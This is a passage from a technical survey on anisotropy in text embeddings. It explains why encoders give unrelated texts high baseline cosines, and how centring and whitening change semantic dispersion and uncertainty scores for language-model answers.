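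The hull beat Semantic Volume in 19 of the 20 combinations and tied in one. It beat semantic entropy in 13 and did worse in seven. Semantic Volume did worse than semantic entropy for all four models on TriviaQA, whereas Li and colleagues had found the opposite on that dataset with a much smaller model.

The archetypes can also help to choose an answer. Phillips and colleagues rank each answer by its distance from its neighbours, its distance from the centroid, and how much it relies on rarely used archetypes, then pick the least unusual one. On questions where the samples included both right and wrong answers, this reduced the error rate by 2 to 31 percentage points in 15 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, where very few of the sampled answers were right when the default answer was wrong.

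## Embeddings that crowd into a narrow cone, from GPT-2 to current encoders

In the tests by Bhardwaj and colleagues, the same score could be useful with one encoder and worthless with another. Encoders differ in their baseline cosine, the average cosine similarity they give to unrelated texts. In the last layer of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it is almost 1. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, drew 2,000 random vectors from Wikipedia text and found a mean cosine of 0.997, which means the vectors all lie in a narrow cone. Ten answers with a mean cosine of 0.99 in this space would be less alike than random text.

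OpenAI built GPT-2 to predict text rather than compare it, and several current encoders have baselines near 0.1. But the text experiments on Directional Concentration Uncertainty use e5-large-v2, which belongs to a family of encoders with a high baseline.

### How researchers found the cone

Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, studied older methods such as word2vec and GloVe, which give each word one fixed vector. In every set of vectors they tested, the average vector was roughly a sixth to a half as long as a typical vector, which corresponds to a baseline cosine of about 0.03 to 0.25. After they subtracted this average, about ten of the 300 directions still dominated. The top two partly reflected how common a word is.

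The effect was much stronger in models that compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, compared random words in every layer of three such models: ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. In GPT-2, the average cosine similarity was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and rose to nearly 1 in layer 12. The only layer without a cone was ELMo's input layer, which ignores context.

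Ethayarajh also showed how a cone can reverse the meaning of a result. If the vectors for one word in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95, but random words average 0.99, then the word's occurrences are less alike than random words, even though 0.95 looks like near-perfect agreement. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the random-word baseline from every measurement. After this correction, words from the same sentence were no more alike in GPT-2 than words chosen at random.

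### What the baseline cosine detects

For unit vectors, the baseline cosine equals the squared length of the average embedding, just as the expected cosine between two answers to one prompt equals A².

The baseline therefore detects a direction that all texts share, but no other kind of unevenness. If half of all texts had one embedding and the other half had its opposite, the baseline would be 0, even though all the embeddings would lie on a single line in a space of hundreds of dimensions.

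Other measures compare directions in the embedding space. For each unit vector c, Mu and Viswanath sum exp(c·v) over all word vectors v, then divide the smallest sum by the largest. A ratio of 1 means that no direction stands out. They estimated 0.7 for word2vec and 0.065 for GloVe. Part of this gap comes from length, because GloVe's vectors are about four times as long and the exponential magnifies differences between long vectors.

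*Compression Hacking* (Zang, Ning and colleagues, 2025) examines the internal vectors of recent language models, including Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. It divides the largest eigenvalue of the vectors' covariance matrix by the smallest. Because the vectors are centred first, this ratio detects an uneven spread but misses the shared direction that the baseline cosine detects.

### Rare words, dominant coordinates and attention

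Gao, He and colleagues (2019) gave an early explanation of the cone in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*. A language model scores possible next words using a vector for each word. Each training step moves the correct word's vector towards the model's current internal state and all other word vectors away from it. Rare words are almost never correct, so nearly every step pushes their vectors away. Their vectors therefore receive almost the same pushes and end up pointing in similar directions.

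Most words are rare in this sense. In the English–German translation data that Gao and colleagues used, more than 90% of words had a frequency below 1 in 10,000. Their proof requires all the internal states to lie on one side of the origin, which they argue is almost always true in practice.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that very few coordinates can produce the cone. A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so they averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens. In two layers of the language model XLNet, one of the 768 coordinates accounted for at least 99% of the average cosine. In GPT-2's last layer, where the average cosine was 0.885, three coordinates accounted for 97% of it.

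They also set individual coordinates to zero and measured how much the models' predictions changed. The coordinates that dominated the cosine were not the ones that affected the predictions most. A cosine between such vectors therefore barely reflects most of what the model represents.

In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) found significant anisotropy in all the character and byte models they tested, though such models should have little if rare words were the whole cause. The speech models had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.2 in every layer. Most image models were also anisotropic, but most convolutional networks, an older design for images, were not.

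Godey and colleagues suggest that self-attention causes embeddings to crowd into a narrow cone. In a Transformer, the architecture of these language models, self-attention sets how much each token draws on the others. It does this by taking dot products between vectors called queries and keys. As BERT trained, its average query and average key drifted along a common line, which made the dot products larger and let the model concentrate its attention on a few tokens. Attention also became more concentrated when the researchers added a shared vector to the inputs of an untrained Transformer layer.

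In a reply from the same year, *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, Machina and Mercer (2024) find that the large Pythia models, which are Transformers, have no cone and adjust their final normalisation layer in a way that spreads the vectors out. So attention may encourage a cone, but it doesn't make one unavoidable. *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* reports that models whose internal vectors spread more widely tend to predict text better.

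### How contrastive training sets the baseline

Contrastive training turns a language model into an encoder by showing it pairs of related texts, such as a question and its answer. For each text, the encoder has to pick out the match from many unrelated candidates. The usual loss is

−log [ exp(c⁺/τ) / (exp(c⁺/τ) + Σ exp(c⁻/τ)) ],

where c⁺ is the cosine with the match and each c⁻ is the cosine with an unrelated text. The temperature τ controls how strongly a difference in cosine counts. It has nothing to do with the temperature for sampling answers.

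Adding the same amount to every cosine leaves this loss unchanged, because the amount cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction. Training therefore controls the gap in cosine between related and unrelated texts, but not the baseline.

The temperature τ determines how far the match's cosine must exceed those of unrelated texts. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Text Embeddings by Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training*, trained the E5 encoders with a temperature of 0.01 and batches of 32,768 pairs. If all the unrelated texts have the same cosine, the match needs a gap of about 15τ, or 0.15, to receive 99% of the softmax probability. At a temperature of 0.05, it would need a gap of 0.75. Since no cosine can exceed 1, unrelated texts could have cosines as high as 0.85 at a temperature of 0.01, but only 0.25 at 0.05.

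A temperature of 0.05 is common. *Training LLMs to be Better Text Embedders through Bidirectional Reconstruction* (2025) uses it. In an online discussion, *Embeddings and Cosine Similarity*, E5's developer says it is the default in the sentence-transformers library. The developer also says that lower temperatures concentrate the cosines in a narrow range but improved ranking in preliminary experiments.

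The Hugging Face model card for *E5-large* gives 0.7 to 1.0 as the usual range of cosines and attributes this to the low temperature. Both this card and the one for a later version, *e5 small v2*, include the same question about the range.

The calculation above shows that a low temperature allows a high baseline, but not that it forces one. The starting point probably matters too. Wang and colleagues started from BERT and similar models, whose embeddings tend to lie in a cone already, and at a temperature of 0.01 the loss does little to spread them out. Training encoders that differ only in temperature would test this explanation.

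### Measured baselines

Several groups have measured baselines for other purposes. *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues, 2023) compared Wikipedia sentences in six languages. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) and *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used language models' answers. For E5, the table uses three pairs of unrelated sentences that the user GiliGold posted in *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences*.

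| Encoder or model | Texts | Baseline cosine | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Wikipedia | 0.997 | Ono and colleagues |
| RoBERTa | Wikipedia | 0.954 | Ono and colleagues |
| BERT | Wikipedia | 0.821 | Ono and colleagues |
| E5 | Three pairs of sentences | about 0.75 | GiliGold |
| SimCSE-RoBERTa | Wikipedia | 0.475 | Ono and colleagues |
| SimCSE-BERT | Wikipedia | 0.386 | Ono and colleagues |
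| Multilingual Sentence-BERT | Wikipedia, six languages | 0.27 | Hämmerl and colleagues |
| text-embedding-3-small | Answers to different prompts | about 0.11 (median) | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Random pairs of answers | about 0.10 | Qiu and colleagues |
| word2vec | Single words | 0.059 | Ono and colleagues |

The texts differ between rows, so small differences in baseline mean little. The large differences show that only some encoders have a severe cone. The SimCSE versions of BERT and RoBERTa, which are trained contrastively without labelled pairs, have less than half the baseline of the ordinary versions. Multilingual Sentence-BERT is fine-tuned from XLM-R, whose own baseline is 0.99.

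The encoder rows apply to scores that use an external encoder. EigenScore instead takes its vectors from inside the answering model, where a cone like GPT-2's is more likely.

### What a shared component does to the scores

Suppose that every embedding contains the same component, with squared length b. Each unit embedding can then be written as

uᵢ = √b · m + √(1 − b) · vᵢ,

where m is the shared direction and vᵢ is the remainder, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. Multiplying two such embeddings gives

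cosine of uᵢ and uⱼ = b + (1 − b) × (cosine of vᵢ and vⱼ).

If the remainders of unrelated texts have an average cosine of 0, the baseline is b.

The table is for ten unrelated answers, whose remainders are all at right angles to each other. It assumes 1,024 dimensions and uses the shortcut formula for κ.

| b | Mean cosine | Fitted κ | Trace score | Distance from centroid | Isotropy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
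| 0 | 0 | 360 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 550 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 750 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 4,000 | 0.225 | 0.47 | 0.45 |

At a baseline of b = 0.75, ten unrelated answers have a κ of about 4,000. In an encoder with no shared component, answers would need a mean cosine of 0.75 to reach that κ. At b = 0.10, the level of the OpenAI and Qwen encoders, the shared component barely changes the trace and isotropy scores but raises κ by about 50%.

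The formula can also be turned round. If c is the measured cosine, the cosine of the remainders is

(c − b) / (1 − b).

The Canberra answers had a mean cosine of 0.75. With a baseline of 0.10, their remainders have a mean cosine of 0.72, which is strong agreement, but with a baseline of 0.75 the remainders' mean cosine is 0.

Subtracting the baseline without dividing, as Ethayarajh does, sets unrelated texts to 0 but leaves a different maximum for each encoder. Perfect agreement would score 0.90 with a baseline of 0.10, but 0.25 with a baseline of 0.75. In the discussion that GiliGold started, E5's developer suggests the formula 2(c − 0.85)/0.3, which maps cosines from 0.7 to 1.0 onto −1 to 1. A typical unrelated pair with a cosine of 0.75 then scores −0.67, which a reader could mistake for opposite meanings.

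### When the ranking survives

According to E5's model card, the narrow range shouldn't matter because retrieval depends on the order of the scores, not their values. This is correct if the shared component is constant. A higher cosine between remainders then always gives a higher measured cosine, so the mean cosine ranks prompts as it would without the component. R̄, κ and the trace score also keep the same ranking if the number of answers is fixed.

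The Radial Dispersion Score also keeps its ranking, because subtracting the centroid removes the shared component and every distance shrinks by the same factor, √(1 − b). A cone therefore doesn't necessarily harm clustering. For example, k-means, which assigns each text to its nearest cluster centre, finds the same groups when all distances shrink equally. The E5 encoders had the best results on MTEB, a benchmark that includes clustering tasks, when Wang and colleagues released them. A fixed distance limit, like the one Raveendran and colleagues tuned, would still need a new value.

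Semantic isotropy has no such guarantee, because it depends on how the eigenvalues share out the total. Take two invented sets of ten answers:

- In the first set, the answers form two equal camps. The remainders are identical within a camp and at right angles between camps.
- In the second set, the remainders have a cosine of 0.8 between every pair.

With no shared component, the first set has an isotropy score of 0.30 and the second has 0.38. At b = 0.75, the scores are 0.16 and 0.12, so the order reverses. Even a constant shared component can therefore change the AUROC of the isotropy score, though not the AUROC of the mean cosine.

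Rounding can also make rankings unreliable when the cone is extremely narrow. At GPT-2's baseline of 0.997, two prompts whose remainders have mean cosines of 0.4 and 0.6 differ by only 0.0006 in measured cosine, about one rounding step in 16-bit half precision, a format used to save memory.

### When the ranking changes

The argument for E5 assumes that b is the same for every prompt. Hämmerl and colleagues found that the baseline of multilingual Sentence-BERT depends heavily on language. It was 0.17 for English and Turkish, 0.28 for Sundanese and 0.59 for Swahili. English answers whose remainders have a cosine of 0.5 would have a measured cosine of about 0.585, roughly the same as ten unrelated answers in Swahili. A program that sent the most uncertain questions to a human reviewer would tend to miss the ones in Swahili.

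Length may have a similar effect. GiliGold's three pairs of unrelated sentences had an average cosine of 0.75, while four pairs of single words (one of them a nonsense word) averaged 0.83. Seven pairs are very weak evidence, but if the difference is real, a model would seem more certain on questions with one-word answers than on questions with full-sentence answers.

Some formatting differences seem to matter less. Qiu and colleagues used Qwen3-Embedding-8B to compare 500 pairs of answers and correlated each pair's cosine similarity with its similarity in other properties. The rank correlation was 0.08 for length, 0.14 for use of lists, −0.02 for use of headings and about 0.54 for grammatical profile, such as the mix of nouns and verbs. But all these pairs answered the same prompt, so the result doesn't show whether short answers as a group have a higher baseline.

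A coordinate can also distort the ranking without raising the baseline. Timkey and van Schijndel distinguish a large, nearly constant coordinate, which adds about the same amount to every cosine, from one that averages zero but varies widely. For example, a single coordinate might hold half of each embedding's squared length, with a sign that depends only on whether the text ends with a full stop. It would add 0.5 to the cosine between two texts with the same ending and subtract 0.5 if the endings differ. With an even mix of endings, the coordinate would add nothing to the baseline, but punctuation would largely determine which answers look alike.

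Real models come close to this. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed one coordinate from the last layer of XLNet, the cosines between the remaining vectors explained only 3% of the variation in the original cosines, compared with 5% in BERT's second-to-last layer. The dominant coordinates were strongly related to a token's position and punctuation.

GPT-2's cone also involves more than a constant shift. Ono and colleagues compared the model's cosines with human ratings of word relatedness and found a rank correlation of 0.26, which rose to 0.62 after whitening. Removing a constant component would not have changed the order of the cosines, or therefore the rank correlation, so the original cosines must have ranked many pairs wrongly.

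In other cases, training doesn't determine the cosines at all, as Steck and colleagues argued in 2024 for linear models. Suppose a system learns one vector for each user and one for each product, and its loss is computed from the dot products between users and products. Doubling the first coordinate of every user vector and halving it in every product vector leaves these dot products unchanged. But two users at (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0, move to (2, 1) and (2, −1), with a cosine of 0.6. Unless another part of the loss rules out this change, both values are equally valid. The problem doesn't carry over directly to encoders such as E5, because their loss uses cosines, and stretching one coordinate would change that loss.

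Before using an encoder to measure dispersion, a researcher can measure its baseline by comparing answers to different prompts, separately for each language and for short and long answers. If the baselines are about the same, the rescaling formula can put the mean cosine on a common scale with a single b; otherwise, each group needs its own b. This check doesn't reveal coordinates that average zero but vary widely. Finding those requires the covariance of the embeddings, which whitening also uses.

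## Whitening embeddings before measuring spread

In August 2026, Ono and colleagues whitened the embeddings of seven models before running a test for social bias. The average cosine between unrelated texts fell to almost 0 in every model, and 22 of the 70 test results gained or lost statistical significance. Whitening could also correct dispersion scores, but tests on current encoders mostly count against using it in full, and it fails completely if a researcher fits it to the ten answers being measured.

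### Centring, PCA whitening and ZCA whitening

All three methods start by embedding a reference set of texts and computing the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the embeddings. Σ is a d by d table of how the coordinates vary together. Centring replaces each embedding x with x − μ.

Whitening also evens out the variance. It uses the decomposition Σ = UΛUᵀ, where the columns of U are perpendicular directions called principal components and Λ lists the variance λ along each one. The two common forms are

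PCA whitening: z = Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ (x − μ)

ZCA whitening: z = U Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ (x − μ).

PCA whitening projects the centred embedding onto each principal component and divides each coordinate by that component's standard deviation, √λ. ZCA whitening then rotates the result back towards the original axes. Both give the reference embeddings uncorrelated dimensions with a variance of 1. ZCA moves the embeddings the least on average.

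PCA and ZCA whitening differ only by a rotation, so they produce identical cosines and Euclidean distances. The choice matters only for scores that depend on the axes, such as the ℓ1 Radial Dispersion Score. PCA whitening has an advantage there because two encoders that differ only by a rotation have the same coordinates along their principal components, apart from signs. Their ℓ1 scores would therefore agree after PCA whitening but not after ZCA whitening.

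An older method by Mu and Viswanath subtracts the mean, deletes the few directions with the most variance, and leaves the others unchanged. Su and colleagues proposed whitening for sentence embeddings in 2021. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) describes their method, including a version that keeps only some of the components, which saves storage and often improves search. *WhiteningBERT* (2021) also applied the same formula to sentence embeddings.

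### Seven models before and after

Ono and colleagues fitted one ZCA map per model, using up to 100,000 words or sentences from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They added 0.001 to every eigenvalue so that whitening would not greatly amplify directions with almost no variance. They compared 2,000 random vectors from the same collection. The last column below is calculated as 1/√d, the standard deviation of the cosine between random directions in d dimensions.

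| Model | Dimensions | Mean cosine before | Mean cosine after | Standard deviation after | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 0.997 | 0.001 | 0.042 | 0.036 |
| RoBERTa | 768 | 0.954 | 0.001 | 0.048 | 0.036 |
| BERT | 768 | 0.821 | 0.002 | 0.043 | 0.036 |
| SimCSE-RoBERTa | 768 | 0.475 | 0.001 | 0.041 | 0.036 |
| SimCSE-BERT | 768 | 0.386 | 0.001 | 0.042 | 0.036 |
| GloVe | 100 | 0.192 | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.100 |
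| word2vec | 300 | 0.059 | 0.013 | 0.067 | 0.058 |

The average similarity falls almost automatically, because subtracting a collection's mean embedding brings the average dot product between its texts to about 0, even if the encoder is useless.

The standard deviations are more informative. After whitening, the cosines of unrelated texts vary only slightly more than those of random directions, so the cosine has a known null distribution. With a 768-dimensional model, a whitened cosine of 0.2 is nearly five standard deviations above the mean for unrelated texts.

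### What happened to the bias test

The Word Embedding Association Test checks whether one group of words, such as flowers, is closer to pleasant words than another group, such as insects. Each flower or insect word's score is its average cosine with the pleasant words minus its average cosine with the unpleasant ones. The effect size is the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores across both groups.

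A constant shared component can't change this effect size. It adds the same amount to every cosine, which cancels in the subtraction, and shrinks the differences by a common factor, which cancels in the division. So if whitening changes the result, the cause must be something other than a constant baseline, such as a few directions with much more variance than the rest.

Ono and colleagues ran ten such tests on each model. After whitening, 48 of the 70 results kept their significance status, 12 lost significance and 10 gained it. The largest reversal was in GPT-2. Before whitening, its embeddings associated pleasant words more strongly with weapons than with musical instruments (effect size −0.87), and afterwards they showed the expected opposite association (1.05).

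People reliably associate flowers and instruments with pleasantness, so the two tests of these associations have a plausible right answer. The number of significant results on them rose from 10 to 13 out of 14. The exception is SimCSE-RoBERTa, whose effect for instruments and weapons dropped from 1.47 to 0.15. For the other tests, it's harder to say which result is correct because the experiment has no independent measure of the associations these models learned. Eight of the 12 results that lost significance concern race.

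Some of the changes are also small. For example, one of SimCSE-BERT's race results counts as lost because its p-value rose from 0.022 to 0.100. A model's anisotropy poorly predicted how many of its results would change. RoBERTa, with a baseline cosine of 0.954, had one change, while word2vec, with 0.059, had three. Ono and colleagues recommend reporting results with and without whitening.

### Centring alone leaves distances unchanged

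Subtracting the same vector from every answer's embedding doesn't change the distances between answers or from each answer to the centroid. The Radial Dispersion Score therefore stays the same, as does the trace score when it is computed as the mean squared distance from the centroid. Cosines change because they depend on the angle between embeddings at the origin, and the subtraction shifts the embeddings relative to the origin.

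The distance scores change only if the researcher then rescales the centred vectors to length 1. Suppose that the Canberra answers contain a constant shared component with b = 0.5, and that centring removes it:

| Score | Original | Centred | Centred and rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Trace score | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.375 |
| Sum of Euclidean distances | 1.65 | 1.65 | 2.33 |

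Each centred vector here has squared length 1 − b, so rescaling multiplies every distance by the same factor. As before, the ranking does not change if b is constant.

Centring and rescaling can change the ranking of prompts when the answers to some lie closer to the reference mean than the answers to others. After centring, an answer u has squared length 1 − 2(u·μ) + ‖μ‖². Suppose ‖μ‖ = 0.7 and two prompts are tied, each with a mean cosine of 0.85 between its answers. If the first prompt's answers have a cosine of 0.8 with the mean direction, their squared length after centring is 0.37, and rescaling gives a mean cosine of 0.59. If the second prompt's answers have a cosine of 0.6 with the mean direction, their squared length is 0.65 and the mean cosine is 0.77.

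This could be a real correction, for instance if the first prompt is in a language with a high baseline. It could also add noise, because a centred vector with a length near 0 has an unstable direction.

### Whitening changes which differences count

Whitening divides the difference between two answers by the standard deviation in each direction. If δₖ is their difference along principal component k, the new squared distance is

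δ₁²/λ₁ + δ₂²/λ₂ + … + δ_d²/λ_d.

Suppose two answers to one prompt differ by 0.3 along a direction with variance 0.01, and two answers to another prompt differ by 0.1 along a direction with variance 0.0005. The squared distances are 0.09 and 0.01 before whitening but 9 and 20 after it, so whitening gives the second prompt the greater spread.

Whether the new order is better depends on what the directions represent. Whitening helps if the first direction mostly reflects punctuation and the second separates one date from another, but it does harm if the first separates subjects and the second is noise. Variance alone doesn't show which case applies.

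Volume scores can be an exception, because a fixed linear map multiplies the volume of every full-dimensional shape by the same factor. If the hull in the method of Phillips and colleagues has eleven archetypes in a ten-dimensional space shared by all prompts, whitening that space shifts the logarithm of every volume by the same amount. Apart from any effect of the small stabilising constant, the volumes keep the same ranking unless the researcher rescales the answers to length 1 after whitening.

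### Why ten answers can't supply their own map

Whitening the ten answers to a prompt with their own mean and covariance erases the information the score depends on. Every pair of answers ends up the same distance apart, as long as N is no larger than d and no answer lies in the affine span of the others.

To see why, put the centred answers in the rows of an N by d matrix X, and write its singular value decomposition as X = PSVᵀ. The matrix P has N − 1 perpendicular columns of length 1, each of which sums to 0. S holds the amount of spread in each direction. The answers' covariance is VS²Vᵀ/(N − 1), so whitening divides by S and leaves only √(N − 1)·P. The dot products between the whitened answers are then

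(N − 1)·PPᵀ = (N − 1)·(I − J/N),

where J is a matrix of ones. The original positions have dropped out entirely. Every pair has a squared distance of 2(N − 1), which is 18 for ten answers, and a cosine of −1/(N − 1), or −0.11.

After the whitened embeddings are rescaled to length 1, R̄ is 0, the trace score is 1 and the isotropy score is 0.95 for every prompt. In the Canberra example, the Sydney answer would be exactly as far from each paraphrase as the paraphrases are from each other.

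Exact repeats break the assumption, but the score is still not useful. If the ten answers contain k different strings, the mean squared distance from the centroid before rescaling is 0.9(k − 1), so the score only counts distinct strings. Semantic entropy was designed to improve on that kind of count.

Adding a stabilising constant makes the problem less obvious but does not solve it. With a constant of 0.001, ten answers with cosines of 0.95 would have a variance of about 0.85 in each direction after whitening, and ten answers with cosines of 0.20 would have 0.99, although the original variances differ by a factor of 16.

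Pooling the answers to several prompts isn't enough if the pool still has fewer points than the embedding space has dimensions. For example, a hundred prompts with ten answers each give 1,000 points. In a 1,024-dimensional space, full whitening would make all of them equidistant, whichever prompt they came from.

### Choosing a reference set

The map therefore has to come from a separate set of texts, and the set has to be much larger than d. Even if the true variance were the same in every direction, a finite sample would make it look uneven. The Marchenko–Pastur law from random-matrix theory gives the approximate range of estimated variances, as multiples of the true one:

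(1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))²,

where n is the number of independent reference texts. For d = 1,024, the range is 0.81 to 1.21 with 100,000 texts, 0.46 to 1.74 with 10,000 and 0.08 to 2.94 with 2,000. In the last case, whitening would exaggerate squared differences in the weakest direction about twelvefold. Ten answers to the same question count for less than ten independent texts, so a pool of answers has to be larger than n suggests.

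Low-variance directions may also be mostly encoder noise. Zang and colleagues found that the variances of language models' internal vectors fall off exponentially over the leading components and then level out in a long tail of small, nearly equal values, which they attribute to noise. Full whitening gives every direction in that tail the same weight as a leading one.

One remedy is to keep only the leading components. Another is shrinkage, which replaces the covariance matrix with

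(1 − β)Σ + βcI.

This gives full whitening at β = 0, and only centring and an equal rescaling of all directions at β = 1. Ledoit and Wolf's standard version uses the average variance for c and estimates β from the data. Zang and colleagues, who measure how much language models compress information, use the largest variance for c and a default β of 0.9. The largest variance in their matrix therefore exceeds the smallest by at most 11%, so whitening with that matrix would do little more than centre the embeddings.

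The small constant that prevents division by zero also acts as shrinkage, and its strength depends on the scale of the vectors. Embeddings of length 1 have an average variance of (1 − b)/d per direction, where b is the baseline cosine and d is the number of dimensions. With b = 0.72 and 1,024 dimensions, that is about 0.00027. The constant of 0.001 that Ono and colleagues used would be almost four times as large and would leave most directions nearly unchanged. A constant of 0.000001 would have hardly any effect.

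The kind of reference text also matters. Wikipedia sentences are easy to get, but a model's answers have their own style and layout, so their mean will differ from Wikipedia's and part of the shared component will remain after centring. A pool of answers to other prompts removes more of it. Using a separate pool for each model puts their dispersion scores on different scales, which makes the models harder to compare. A single pool with equal numbers of answers from every model avoids this problem.

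In *USTCCTSU at SemEval-2024 Task 1* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024), the choice of reference text mattered as much as whitening itself. The task was to predict human ratings of how closely related pairs of Spanish sentences are, without using labelled Spanish data. Without whitening, XLM-R's scores had a rank correlation of 0.591 with those ratings. Whitening with text from all the other available languages raised it to 0.638, and whitening with only Kinyarwanda and Indonesian text raised it to 0.689. Choosing those two languages relied on labelled data in other languages, which someone scoring a model's answers may not have.

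The reference texts also need the same input format as the answers, including any instruction the encoder expects before the text. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (Ren, Sun and Liang, 2025) compared the mean embedding of multilingual-e5-large-instruct with and without instructions. A search instruction barely changed the mean's direction (a cosine of 0.991 with the original mean), but a classification instruction rotated it by about 30 degrees. Language had less effect than the classification instruction, with a cosine of 0.973 between the mean over ten languages and the English mean.

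### A large fall in cosine, a small gain in rank

*Semantic Matching of Behavioral Primitives for MUD-Based IoT Device Identification* (Witt and Habibi Gharakheili, June 2026) used whitening to identify devices such as cameras and smart plugs from their network connections. Each device has a profile of rules describing the connections it is expected to make. Witt and Habibi Gharakheili embedded 1,023 of these rules from 28 devices and averaged the embeddings for each device.

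Before whitening, the 28 averages had a mean cosine of 0.948. Whitening the rules before averaging them reduced it to 0.073. The effective rank, an estimate of how many independent directions the vectors use, rose only from 23.1 to 26.5.

The two measures behave differently because mean cosine includes the shared direction and effective rank evidently doesn't. With a mean cosine of 0.948, nearly all of the vectors' squared length lies along one direction, so an effective rank of 23 is possible only after centring. After centring, 28 vectors can span at most 27 directions, and these already used most of them. The fall in cosine therefore mainly reflects the removal of a common component. Witt and Habibi Gharakheili note that whitening adds no information about the devices.

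Whitening made the existing information easier to use. When the rules in a query had no exact match in any profile, it raised the share of devices identified correctly by 14 to 38 percentage points for the method that compares averages. For a method that matches rules one by one, the change ranged from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 25. Many test queries came from the same rules used to fit the whitening map, so the gains may be smaller on new text.

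The number of components probably mattered here. The encoder has 1,024 dimensions, but only 710 of the rules are distinct, so full whitening would have put nearly all of their embeddings at right angles to one another. Witt and Habibi Gharakheili kept 256 components. Even that is a lot, since 45 components hold 90% of the variance. Whitening raised the other 211 components' share of the variance from less than 10% to 82%.

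### Does whitening help on other tasks?

The standard task closest to measuring dispersion is scoring the similarity of sentence pairs and comparing the scores with human ratings. Whitening can improve results on this task for models that weren't trained to compare sentences. On one such benchmark, STS-B, Ono and colleagues found that whitening raised GPT-2's rank correlation with the ratings from 0.43 to 0.60 but lowered ordinary BERT's from 0.63 to 0.58.

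Encoders trained for sentences did worse after whitening. SimCSE-BERT fell from 0.84 to 0.79 and SimCSE-RoBERTa from 0.85 to 0.81. Hämmerl and colleagues found that multilingual Sentence-BERT lost between 0.007 and 0.027 on each of their four cross-lingual similarity sets. The same encoder improved slightly at finding a sentence's translation, from 85.2% to 87.4%, while XLM-R, the model it was fine-tuned from, rose from 50.4% to 70.0%. Hämmerl and colleagues fitted the whitening map to the test sentences themselves, which is possible with a large test set but not with ten answers.

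Ren and colleagues ran the broadest test on current encoders, using a large collection of classification, retrieval and other tasks. They fitted each correction to 100,000 Wikipedia sentences and rescaled the corrected embeddings to length 1. The table shows the change in average score, in percentage points. The baseline cosine is the squared length of their reported mean embedding.

| Encoder | Baseline cosine | Remove mean direction | Centre and remove top component | Full PCA whitening |
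|---|---|---|---|---|
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 0.72 | +0.62 | +0.56 | −5.18 |
| snowflake-arctic-embed-m | 0.58 | +0.69 | +0.87 | −0.64 |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 0.35 | +0.23 | +0.26 | −1.79 |
| nomic-embed-text-v1 | 0.35 | +0.08 | +0.07 | −0.70 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.04 | −0.05 | −0.02 | −0.64 |

Full whitening made every encoder worse, especially the one with the narrowest cone. Removing a single direction helped a little where the baseline was high. Removing a random direction had almost no effect, so the choice of direction matters. Centring without rescaling also had little effect, between −0.14 and +0.07 points.

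In a larger test of 38 encoders, removing the mean direction clearly improved classification for 29 and clearly harmed it for none. But Ren and colleagues had deliberately added encoders with large means after early results suggested that these would benefit, so 29 out of 38 overstates how often the correction would help encoders in general.

They suggest that some unevenness is useful because it keeps groups of related texts apart. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) describes a similar trade-off, in which an even spread suits similarity and retrieval while tight groups benefit classification and clustering. Amplified noise is another possible cause. Ren and colleagues kept every component, added a constant of only 0.000001, and didn't test shrinkage or fewer components. Their results are good evidence against full whitening as a default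 but don't rule out milder versions.

Whitening can still help a method that needs uncorrelated coordinates. *Hierarchical Semantic Retrieval with Cobweb* (2025) sorts documents into a tree before searching it, and whitening improved its results with all three encoders on both datasets.

Sometimes a simpler fix gives much of the benefit. *Fusion Embedding* (2026) subtracted the mean and divided each coordinate by its standard deviation, ignoring correlations. With plain captions as input, where the mean cosine was 0.946, this raised the share of searches with the right result in the top ten from 47.5% to 59.0%. With the input format the encoder was designed for, the mean cosine was 0.61 to 0.64, and the share rose from 59.3% to 62.6%. Using the right format thus seems to have improved retrieval about as much as standardising the coordinates did with plain captions.

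### The missing test on uncertainty scores

No published study seems to whiten embeddings before scoring a language model's uncertainty. The closest methods only reduce the number of dimensions. Phillips and colleagues scale each answer's embedding to length 1 and project it onto principal components, but they don't describe dividing each component by its standard deviation. *Semantic Volume*, by Li and colleagues, does the same before taking the log-determinant.

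A newer method, *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)* (2026), builds a graph of similarities between answers and computes an entropy from it. None of its four stages whitens the embeddings. It also puts the question before each answer when encoding. This gives short answers some context, but the repeated text probably raises the cosines between answers and enlarges their shared component.

A direct comparison would be cheap, because it could reuse answers and correctness labels from an earlier experiment. It should include at least one encoder with a low baseline, such as all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and one with a high baseline, such as an E5 model. For each encoder, researchers would fit the maps to answers from a separate set of questions and compare:

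- the original embeddings
- embeddings after centring and rescaling
- embeddings without the top component
- whitened embeddings, both with shrinkage and without
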